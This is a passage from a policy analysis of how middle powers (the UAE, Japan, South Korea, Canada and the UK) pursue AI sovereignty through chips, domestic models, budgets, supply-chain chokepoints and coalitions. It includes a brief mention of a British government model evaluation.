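The war helped the UAE get chips but also made it a worse place to put them. Satellite images suggested in July that work on Stargate UAE was moving forward, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts should still begin operating in 2026.

### Nvidia, Congress and a threatened tax

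Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 as chief executive of Nvidia, the Gulf's main chip supplier. He had promoted "sovereign AI" to Gulf rulers in person. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the chip deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully who uses its chips and announce fewer new deals.

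The scandal matters more for its possible effect in Washington. At about the same time, it emerged that Nvidia processors had reached China despite a ban. Leading members of both parties called for chip controls in the annual defence bill. The executive branch issues the licences, but Congress could impose conditions on them. This would affect Saudi Arabia most directly because Humain still depends on licences.

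The UAE's position is also less secure than it was in July. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in the November elections (Combs and Cabral, 2026, *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?*). The new Congress meets in January 2027, three months before the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire. Just Security had predicted that scrutiny of the Emirati deals would intensify if Congress changed hands.

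Trump then threatened the arrangement, eighteen months after he attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi. On 20 November he said that American companies could build data centres in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff and gave no details. According to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), the threat adds to the risk facing $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

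The tax may never be enacted, and its effect would depend on the wording. An Emirati company builds Stargate UAE and American companies operate it, so a tax on building might not apply to OpenAI and Oracle. But if G42 became American to keep its chips, it would be an American company building data centres abroad, which is what Trump said he would tax.

*Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology firms an edge. Firms such as G42 and Humain might well win customers if American cloud companies stayed away, but would still need American chips to serve them.

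### Does hosting give the host power?

American analysts tend to think that hosting American AI facilities gives the Gulf states leverage. Brookings warns that if American AI companies come to depend on facilities abroad, host governments could use that dependence in a crisis, because moving would be slow and expensive. Marks compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord whose tenants cannot easily leave, since their data, models and customers' systems are on its property. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, advised the US government in July 2025 to work with the Gulf states on data centres but to make sure they never overtook the United States in computing power.

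A host country's leverage looks weaker in the Gulf. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would equal about a twentieth of the 20 gigawatts OpenAI has announced with Nvidia and Broadcom. Losing it would hurt OpenAI, but much less than losing American chips would hurt the UAE. Abu Dhabi could do serious damage by cutting off the electricity, but only once, because no American company would build there afterward. Washington, by contrast, can delay each new generation of chips, and old ones lose value quickly.

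American labs have already reserved most of their training capacity through 2027, Marks writes, so the Gulf gets mainly inference, the running of finished models for customers. Labs can move inference to Virginia or Singapore if it is cheaper there, whereas training a frontier model would tie a lab more closely to its host. But nobody has settled whose law would govern a model that an American lab trained in Saudi Arabia. Chinese labs are short of computing power and would be natural customers, but Washington would probably object to their renting American chips.

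Hosting data centres for foreign companies may also cost Saudi Arabia more than it earns in rent. Saudi researchers project that AI data centres could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030. At that scale, the state would have to raise electricity prices or heavily subsidise the foreign companies.

The US government can give American companies orders about what they do abroad, so it has legal power over much of the computing capacity that other countries host. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, announced up to late 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, their share by value was 56%. Local operators accounted for 11% of total value. These figures are rough, because no operator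 could be identified for more than a third of the value, and they predate the largest Gulf deals.

A local data centre would not have helped users of closed models against the June order. Hosting gives a country real independence only if the country owns the chips and runs open models on them. The 100,000 chips a year that G42 hoped for therefore matter more to Emirati autonomy than the larger number meant for American companies.

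If Americans owned most of G42, Washington could exert control over even that company's chips. The UAE's safest computing power would then be whatever its own government agencies buy, since their approval does not expire.

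## Japan and South Korea: treaty allies that supply the chip industry

Japan and South Korea make parts of AI chips that few other countries can make, whereas the Gulf states offer American AI companies electricity and land, which the companies could find elsewhere. Japan and South Korea both have defence treaties with the United States, which keeps tens of thousands of troops in each, and both trade more with China than with any other country.

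Japan and South Korea have conflicting interests. As allies without a leading AI lab, they have reason to want the United States ahead of China. As suppliers, they would rather sell to both countries, but Washington limits what they can sell to China. In December 2024 it extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, including what Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. As buyers of AI, they lost access to Claude Fable and Mythos in June 2026, like everyone else.

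### Japan's "trustworthy" AI

Japan's parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law promotes AI and contains no fines. If an AI system causes harm, the government can investigate and advise the company, which has a duty to cooperate. The law also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body under the prime minister, which drew up a national plan.

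Japan's cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The first problem it addresses is that Japan uses too little AI. Government figures put the share of people who had tried generative AI at about 27% in Japan, against 69% in the United States and 81% in China, and the government eventually wants to reach 80%. Chatham House finds that Japan's motives are mainly economic. The workforce is shrinking fast, and the country already has a strong robotics industry that could use AI.

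The plan's subtitle promises Japan's revival through "trustworthy AI". Officials use the phrase to mean AI that is safe and reliable, that handles Japanese language and customs well, and that Japan can build and check itself. Dependence on foreign technology is also expensive, and in 2024 Japan paid foreign companies about ¥6.7 trillion more for digital services than it earned from selling them.

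Since 2020, the economic security thinking of Japan's governing party has paired "strategic autonomy", which means relying less on others, with "strategic indispensability", which means making sure that others rely on Japan. The second idea applies Hirschman's influence effect. It doesn't require three AI powers, since Japan can be indispensable to an order that the United States leads.

### Money for Japanese models and for Rapidus

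As of December 2025, Japan's industry ministry planned to spend about ¥1 trillion on domestic AI over five years, including roughly ¥387 billion in the financial year to March 2027. Much of the money would support a new company, backed by SoftBank and others, that would pool engineers to train a model with about a trillion parameters.

Japan loosely defines what counts as a domestic AI model. Fujitsu built Takane on a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecoms company KDDI, built Japanese models on Meta's open-weight Llama. Fujitsu and ELYZA may need another foreign model for their next versions.

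Japan's government plans to spend more on chips than on AI models. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido in the financial year to March 2028. Under the ministry's plan of November 2025, state support for Rapidus would reach about ¥2.9 trillion by the end of that year, nearly three times the five-year sum for AI models. The state also holds a special share that lets it veto major decisions. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan would have a second source of advanced chips if a war over Taiwan stopped TSMC's factories. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, because Rapidus uses process technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML.

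Sceptics have concentrated on Rapidus. The company expects to need more than ¥7 trillion by early 2032. It has to win customers from TSMC while skipping several chip generations, since Japanese-owned factories had stopped at much older processes. In 2024 a finance ministry panel noted that Japan had committed ¥3.9 trillion to chips in three years, a larger share of its economy than the United States or Germany had spent. These are reasonable objections to Rapidus as a business, but the factory could be worth having as insurance against losing Taiwan's chip supply, even if it never makes a profit.

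### What Japan signed with Washington

On 28 October 2025, during President Trump's visit to Tokyo, the United States and Japan signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, quantum computing, nuclear fusion and other fields. On AI, they plan to favour innovation in their rules, promote exports of each other's technology, and have their AI safety institutes work together. South Korea signed a similar memorandum with the United States the next day. Neither memorandum is legally binding or includes a promise of access to American models.

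In trade deals the same year, Japan promised to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. Both governments had committed far more money to American industry than to their own AI models.

Japan's dispute with China gave it another reason to stay close to Washington. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify using Japan's armed forces. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they would help the Japanese military. The dispute makes it hard for any Japanese government to treat Chinese AI as a normal alternative, although an American lead in AI would not protect Japan from such a ban.

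Japan's statements, agreements and spending are more consistent with one another than those of most middle powers. It has signed the main Pax Silica texts, buys American processors, and funds domestic models as a fallback and for industrial use. These choices suggest that it wants a secure place in an American order.

### South Korea aims for third place

President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers. That month the government announced $75 billion of public and private investment. According to Chatham House, the government's lead AI strategist wanted "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning that South Korea would not rely on foreign firms or states for any critical part of the system. The strategist also hoped to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the two superpowers' contest over technology. Japanese officials do not describe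 their aims in these terms.

In 2024 an index by the British news company Tortoise ranked South Korea sixth in AI and Japan eleventh. Even coming third would not make South Korea a third pole, because a country could rank third with models that nobody abroad would choose over American or Chinese ones.

The South Korean government's main tool was a contest to build independent "foundation models", large general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular tasks. It launched the contest in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry lends the contestants processors, tests their models, and drops the weakest.

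| Stage | Teams that went through | Who went out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, August 2025 | LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, Upstage | Kakao and nine others, after a competitive review |
| First round, January 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Naver Cloud, for using Chinese components; NC AI, on its score |
| Extra place, February 2026 | Motif Technologies joined the three | Another start-up that applied |
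| Second round, August 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Motif, on usability |
| Third round, due in February 2027 | Two finalists | |

### Naver's Chinese encoder

Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, lost its place because its model contained a vision encoder from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into data that a language model can process. Outside developers noticed the encoder, which Naver had reused with its trained weights almost unchanged. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard part and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry held that a team could borrow published designs but had to reset the weights and train them itself.

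A rival's chief executive also accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese lab Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records for inspection, and the executive apologised.

The ministry's rule does little to protect Korea from losing access to foreign models, since Alibaba cannot withdraw an encoder that Naver already has. The rule makes more sense as a way to build skills, because a team that has trained every part of a model can train the next one when foreign labs stop publishing theirs. But it also pushed Naver out of the contest, and few other Korean companies have both long experience with large models and a huge domestic audience.

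### Why the highest benchmark score lost

Motif's elimination in August led to a different dispute. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure that combines several tests. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores.

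The ministry's scoring system explains how this could happen. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), a report of the ministry's briefing, lists 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users'. The international index counted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted index scores in direct proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points. The gap between first and fourth place was five points in the user scores and 2.4 in the expert scores, so a model that testers found awkward could lose its whole lead from the index. The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had trained its model to the test, and the company found no evidence of this.

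The contest was supposed to choose software that hospitals and factories will use and to find the team most likely to reach the frontier. This kind of scoring is sensible for the first purpose but poor for the second.

### The frontier project

By then the ministry had doubts about the contest. In *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, Nam (2026) reports that the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, believed competition had entered a different phase when Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. The contestants told the ministry that they could not compete at the frontier with the support they had. Each of the two finalists would get about 1,000 processors. Ryu also admitted that the contest had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated".

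The new project starts in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) from the state. About 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and 800 billion won will buy training data. The state will receive shares for its investment so that the public can benefit from any profit, and the companies must add private money. Officials have not decided whether to set up a single special company. The contest continues alongside the project, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

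At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the whole project at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, according to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The total is about $12 billion, roughly what the big American technology companies invested in two weeks of 2025.

Officials differ on what the money should achieve. Ryu's ministry wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, but President Lee told parliament in November that the model should reach world-leading performance. Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026) reports that Lee also called it a national strategic asset.

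Ryu's target is more realistic, but reaching it would do less for South Korea's bargaining power. Korean companies can already download the strongest Chinese open models, so a Korean model that equalled them would barely improve the country's best alternative to American AI. It would help where Chinese models are unacceptable, as in the armed forces, and it would become much more valuable if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights.

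### The domestic critics

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, warned in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without "could become far wider than it is today". He also cited cybersecurity threats when he defended the frontier project before parliament.

Most critics accept that fear but object to the method. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that the country needs two programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little use for the contest's winners. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same datasets and wants the government to define its goal, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

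Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the AI landscape had changed, because American and Chinese models were already improving quickly when the contest began. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote. Park feared that a company with 16 trillion won of capital would become a privileged monopoly and that the government would pressure businesses to invest. Bae replied that, to avoid this kind of favouritism, the ministry had dropped its first plan to give the frontier work to the contest's two finalists.

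Han's criticism is the most damaging, because the contest's organisers could have worked out at the start, rather than after a year, that a lab with 1,000 processors can't reach 95% of a moving frontier.

Others worry that nobody will buy the models. After parliament passed the 2027 budget, business and academic figures told 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, that the state had to create the first demand for Korean AI. The government already has one such programme, "AI for All", which will offer every citizen a free chatbot and AI agents, with capacity for about 10 million users a day. According to *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표* (서, 2026), at least half of the models in each service must be Korean ones that meet the contest's standard, and foreign models can make up no more than 20%, a kind of limit few governments have set for a public service.

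### What the budgets contain

South Korea budgeted about 9.9 trillion won for AI in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. On 2 December 2026 parliament passed a record 2027 budget of 825 trillion won ($621 billion), according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). Officials cite several AI figures for 2027, but these overlap and cannot be added together.

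| 2027 figure (trillion won) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 21.3 | AI, chips, robots and data centres across the government, in President Lee's speech |
| About 16.5 | All government AI spending, as the ministry's share below implies |
| 9.4 | The science ministry's AI spending, 57% of the government total |
| 4.7 | The state's stake in the frontier project, most of the ministry's money for top models |
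| 4.0 | AI research and development |

The Ministry of Science and ICT's share rose by 84% (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*), and the government's finalized research and development budget is 39.4 trillion won (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*).

The money comes largely from the American AI boom. Demand for memory chips has raised tax revenue so much that the government proposed a separate 162 trillion won "Future Fund", financed mostly by the extra tax revenue from chips, to pay for new industries and regional development. The opposition wanted to repay debt instead. Parliament created the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과*. South Korea's attempt to depend less on American AI would be much harder to afford if American AI companies stopped buying Korean memory chips.

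### The Nvidia agreement

The largest hardware deal is also with an American company. On 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia and the South Korean government announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 Nvidia processors by 2030. The government will get about 50,000 for public computing and the national models. Samsung, SK and Hyundai will get up to 50,000 each, mostly for factories and robots, and Naver will get 60,000.

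This would be more than twice as many chips as the EU plans for one gigafactory. But the plan covers several years, and in June 2026 South Korea still had no major publicly known cluster. The companies' processors will probably do more for Korean industry than the contest has, but the supply of all of them depends on the American government's continued goodwill.

South Korea's public statements suggest that it wants a third pole, but its purchases suggest that it wants a good position in the American order. It signed the same Pax Silica texts as Japan. Still, its frontier project is a more serious attempt at independence than anything India has funded, because it devotes 10,000 of the newest processors to one effort.

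### What Korean memory and Japanese materials are worth

An AI processor can work only as fast as its memory feeds it data. High-bandwidth memory delivers data faster by stacking memory chips. In 2025 SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of it, and Micron made the rest, much of it in Japan and Taiwan. A new supplier would need years to match them, and chip designers test each supplier's memory for months before using it.

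Japan's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in the materials and equipment used to make chips. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print circuits on silicon. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop the coating for the most advanced process. A film from the food company Ajinomoto insulates the layers beneath almost every high-end processor. TSMC could not make Nvidia's chips for long if it lost any one of these supplies.

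Winter-Levy recommends positions like these for Chokepoint World. But if Washington repeated the June order and Seoul responded by stopping memory exports, Korean users would lose the models the same evening, while American data centres would keep running on the memory they already have. Nvidia would also have stocks to use up before its deliveries fell. An order as short as the last one could end before the embargo did much harm to American companies.

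If the embargo lasted, it would hurt South Korea badly. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their best customers and give Micron a reason to expand. The government would lose the tax revenue that pays for its AI programmes. The embargo would also delay the government's own order from Nvidia, since Nvidia's processors contain Korean memory.

Washington could also retaliate. Samsung and SK Hynix use American design software and manufacturing equipment, and both have large memory factories in China that need American permission to bring in new machines. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew their open-ended permission and later replaced it with yearly approvals, which give Washington a chance to apply pressure each year.

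In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chip-making materials to South Korea. Its share of South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches silicon, fell from about 40% in 2018 to under 10% in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from above 90% to a little under 80%. Such restrictions therefore hurt the supplier's sales least when the product is hardest to copy, but even then they give the customer a reason to try to copy it. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

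A country can use a chokepoint more easily alongside the United States than against it. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment, in step with American controls aimed at China, although Tokyo Electron was earning a large share of its revenue there. South Korea also has some leverage over China because, according to Liu, it and Germany purified about 69% of the silicon that China used. Using that leverage would invite Chinese retaliation against South Korea's largest trading relationship.

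The June order suggests that controlling a chokepoint doesn't guarantee access. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands each had one, but they lost Fable and Mythos at the same time as countries with nothing to withhold. The test was imperfect, because nobody threatened to stop selling chips or materials, and the officials who wrote the order in a hurry may not have considered suppliers. A permanent ban on Korean users would meet more resistance, because American companies would lobby hard against anything that endangered their memory supply and the government would have months to listen to them.

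Seoul and Tokyo have the most leverage in negotiations before a crisis, when they could ask for guaranteed access in exchange for reliable supply. Neither has obtained such a promise. In October 2025 Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate project, which brought them a customer and plans for data centres in South Korea, but no commitment from the American government. The two countries' leverage may also shrink, because SK Hynix is building a $3.9 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory from 2028, and Micron is expanding in the United States.

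## Canada and the United Kingdom: cooperation among middle powers

Canada and the United Kingdom supply nothing as important to the AI industry as Korean memory or Japanese photoresist. Their main asset is closeness to Washington. Both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Biden's diffusion rule let both buy advanced chips almost freely. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, now argues that closeness to Washington no longer protects a country and that middle powers should act together. British governments have mostly relied on special access to American officials and AI companies.

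### Hegemons and hyperscalers

Carney spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, while President Trump was threatening allies with tariffs and trying to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". The hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest cloud data centres. For most countries, relying on a hyperscaler also means relying on a hegemon, because American cloud companies have to obey the American government.

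According to Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney's speech to World Economic Forum*, Carney credited American hegemony with helping to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security, much as Kindleberger might have. But he complained that great powers now use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons. He said that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon takes what it is offered and competes with other countries to be the most accommodating, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He argued that middle powers could instead share the cost of independence, which is cheaper than each building its own fortress.

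The earlier illustration, with an American model worth 100 and an open-weight alternative worth 70, shows why countries might benefit from sharing the cost of a better alternative. Suppose that raising the alternative to 85 costs 40. A country that paid for this alone would reduce what its American supplier could demand by 15, leaving it 25 worse off. Five countries that split the cost would pay 8 each, and each would get the same reduction of 15. But if they published the model's weights, a sixth country would also gain 15 without paying, so each government has a reason to endorse the project and let the others fund it.

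Carney also told middle powers to apply the same standards to allies and rivals, which Canada has found difficult. In August 2025 Washington imposed sanctions on Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, and American companies had to stop serving her. Policy Options (2026) criticizes Ottawa for being "relatively silent" about the sanctions. In June 2025 Carney's government had also dropped a tax on large technology companies to restart trade talks that Trump had broken off. Trump broke them off again that October, which gives some support to Carney's claim that compliance does not bring safety.

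### Canada's computing power, and Cohere

Canada began its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, before Carney took office. The strategy commits C$2 billion (about US$1.4 billion) over five years: up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies and researchers pay for computing time. Chatham House sees it as a direct response to the high cost of compute and Canada's lack of it. In a November 2025 white paper, the Canadian government also raised the legal concern that another country might claim control over data stored in Canada.

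The first large award went to Cohere, which received up to C$240 million to buy computing power in a new Ontario data centre. CoreWeave, an American company that relies on Nvidia chips, operates the data centre. The Canadian government therefore supported a Canadian developer, but the CLOUD Act and American export rules still apply to the machines it trains on.

Cohere's models lag behind the leading ones, but customers can run them on their own servers. An order like the one against Fable and Mythos would not have affected a bank that did so. Canada can also offer Cohere to partners that lack a strong developer of their own. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. In April Cohere announced a merger, financed in part by Lidl's owner, the Schwarz Group, with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that had already given up competing with the largest labs. One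 company with public-sector customers in two countries has a better chance of success than two subsidised ones, although Germany had to accept that the stronger partner was Canadian.

Hogg (2026) reported in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, showcased the German alliance at an AI conference in September. Canada has also signed looser agreements, including a memorandum on AI with the EU in December 2025 and a technology partnership with Australia and India. These promise cooperation but commit little money.

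In June 2026, shortly before the American order, the Canadian government published a ten-year national AI strategy that emphasises sovereignty and public trust (Aldane, 2026, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*). *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (Global News, 2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details".

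NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) reports that Ottawa's November budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity. That is half the planned size of Stargate UAE and, by the Middle East Institute's ratio, enough for about 250,000 chips. It would change Canada's position far more than the 2024 strategy if companies build it and Canadians, rather than American cloud firms, control it.

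### Carney in Strasbourg, and Canada's absence from Pax Silica

Carney took his argument to Europe in September 2026, during a trade war with the United States, which buys roughly 70% of Canada's exports. He told the European Parliament on 17 September that technology platforms "increasingly seek to act as sovereign powers" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney delivers an address to the European Parliament*, 2026). Damien McElroy, a columnist at The National, linked the trip to middle powers' search for a way around American AI policy in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026).

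The talks were mostly about other things. Von der Leyen floated "associate member" status for Canada, AFP's *EU chief pitches 'associate member' status for Canada* (2026) reported. A senior Canadian official said Ottawa had not proposed that term. Ottawa wanted a partnership centred on investment, with the right for Canadians to live and work in Europe without visas, according to ABC News' *Carney heads to Europe for high-stakes speech and deeper EU ties* (2026).

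The same report describes how differently Canada and the EU responded to Trump. Canada retaliated against American tariffs and rejected terms that Carney said would weaken its sovereignty. The EU has a much larger economy, and its politicians admire Carney's advice, but it shelved its retaliation and accepted tariffs of up to 15% on most of its exports. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the agency that Europe had hoped to preserve American support for NATO and Ukraine, but had gained neither firm security commitments nor stable relations.

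Canada has still not joined Pax Silica. This fits Carney's argument, but it may not have been his choice, since critics of the initiative complain that it excludes Canada. Staying outside has done Canada little harm so far. It can still buy Nvidia chips without an individual licence, and member countries lost access to Fable and Mythos in June, as Canada did.

### What British testers get to see

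Britain's special access begins with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The companies get skilled testing for free, and the government learns about upcoming models.

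The arrangement proved useful in April 2026, when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic announcing it. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. British officials could therefore judge the threat for themselves, while most governments had only Anthropic's account.

But permission to test a model does not include permission to use it. On its face, the June order shut out AISI's British staff. AISI's agreements are also voluntary, so a lab could decide that the American government's testing centre is enough, and Britain would have no legal grounds to object.

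Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said in April that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI, and that Britain would publish in July its best practice for evaluating models. She added that working with those countries should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Britain can share its test methods with other middle powers fairly safely. Sharing confidential results about an unreleased model would be much harder, because a lab would stop cooperating if its results leaked.

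### The Tech Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Britain signed the first of the American Technology Prosperity Deals. Japan and South Korea signed theirs a month later. Around the same time as the British deal, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which was to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips.

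Like the two later memoranda, the British one is not binding, and it was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal. In December 2025 Washington, unhappy with the trade talks on matters such as British food standards and the digital services tax, suspended the memorandum, so the AI agreement became leverage in a trade dispute. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation. The other companies' investments were commercial decisions that did not depend on the memorandum, which is a reason to doubt that it added much.

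Britain had kept its digital services tax when the United States suspended their technology deal. Canada gave up its tax and still ended up in a trade war. Two cases cannot prove Carney right about countries bargaining alone, but neither government got stable terms by doing so.

### Britain's own capacity

Britain's AI plan has three tiers of computing power, which Chatham House lists as public, private but located in Britain, and foreign capacity reached through partners. The largest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, about a fifth as many as Japan plans for Noetra.

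The British government's Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million, invests in British companies instead of building a national model. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge compares it to a venture capital firm. The unit has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London company set up by Google's parent, Alphabet, to design drugs using AI. The investment supports a field in which Britain is strong, but a share in an Alphabet company does not give the government control of it. Another Cambridge body, ai@cam, argued in *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025) that Britain should coordinate its purchasing, competition policy and international partnerships around a single aim.

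For defence, however, Britain has turned to American suppliers. In the week of the Tech Prosperity Deal, the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on military AI. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, accepts that American defence technology is the most advanced and that relying on it reduces British sovereignty, but argues that Britain can develop its own technology without giving up the alliance.

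Andy Burnham's government, new in the summer of 2026, received similar advice on foreign policy as a whole. In *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) argue that Britain should stop attempting too much, and that US–China rivalry gives new value to its role as a "strategic middle power". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain's best asset for this is AISI, which others already want to learn from, but AISI depends on the American companies whose power such a coalition would try to limit.

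RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada form a partnership to put AI into practical use, since both do good research but have often struggled to apply it. RUSI admits that both lack scale. Their combined economies are about a fifth the size of the American one, so they could share tests, standards and customers but could not pay for a frontier lab.

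### Brookings' plan to build and buy together

The September 2026 Brookings paper describes a larger coalition. Europe, Japan and South Korea would start it, and Canada, Britain, India, Australia and the Nordic countries could join later. The coalition would focus on sectors such as hospitals and railways, where Brookings sees the best opening for middle powers.

Members would share large training runs, some model research, data centres, testing, energy investment and certain datasets, because these need scale. Each country would keep control of its own applications and how it deploys them. Competing manufacturers could use federated training to improve a common model without handing over their data. Each factory would train a copy of the model on its own machines and send back only the changes to the parameters, which the coalition would combine.

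Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years. The money would come from a joint European bond, national funds, institutional investors and companies, but public purchasing matters most in the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Participating governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories and open those tenders to one another's suppliers.

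Suppose members promised a tenth of their orders for railway control systems to coalition suppliers for ten years. A South Korean company could win a German contract and borrow against the guaranteed income to develop the system. Data from the trains would then improve the next version. Early orders from airlines similarly made Airbus's first aircraft easier to finance.

Large allocations would need a supermajority vote, so that no member could dominate or block the project, and professionals would make the technical decisions. A country's access to shared computing power and models would depend on what it contributed in money, technology, energy, data or orders, so the sixth country in the illustration could no longer benefit without contributing. Members could still buy from American and Chinese companies.

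| Programme | Size |
|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million (about $0.7 billion) |
| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion (about $1.4 billion) over five years |
| EU gigafactory tender, July 2026 | €30 billion (about $35 billion), at most a third of it public |
| Brookings' proposed coalition | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |
| Stargate in the United States | $500 billion, as announced |
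| Capital spending by five American companies | More than $700 billion in 2026 alone |

The whole coalition would cost about as much as one American project, and its most likely members have so far raised sums in the tens of billions.

### Rival champions, American pressure and small budgets

Each government wants the jobs and the national champion for itself. EU members compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead, while Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology. Brookings replies that the partners bring different things: Japan has robotics and factory data, South Korea has memory chips and Europe has customers. It also contrasts Airbus, which had a company, a balance sheet and orders, with Gaia-X, a project for a shared European cloud that had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for.

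Airbus also shows that a country can return to a joint project after leaving it. The British government left in 1969, and a British company rejoined as a partner ten years later. But an airliner sells for decades, so Airbus had time to catch up with Boeing. An AI model can be out of date within a year, which leaves less time to catch up, and Noetra, the proposed starting point, plans its robotics model for around 2030. The coalition's choice of railways and hospitals as customers makes sense partly because they replace their systems slowly.

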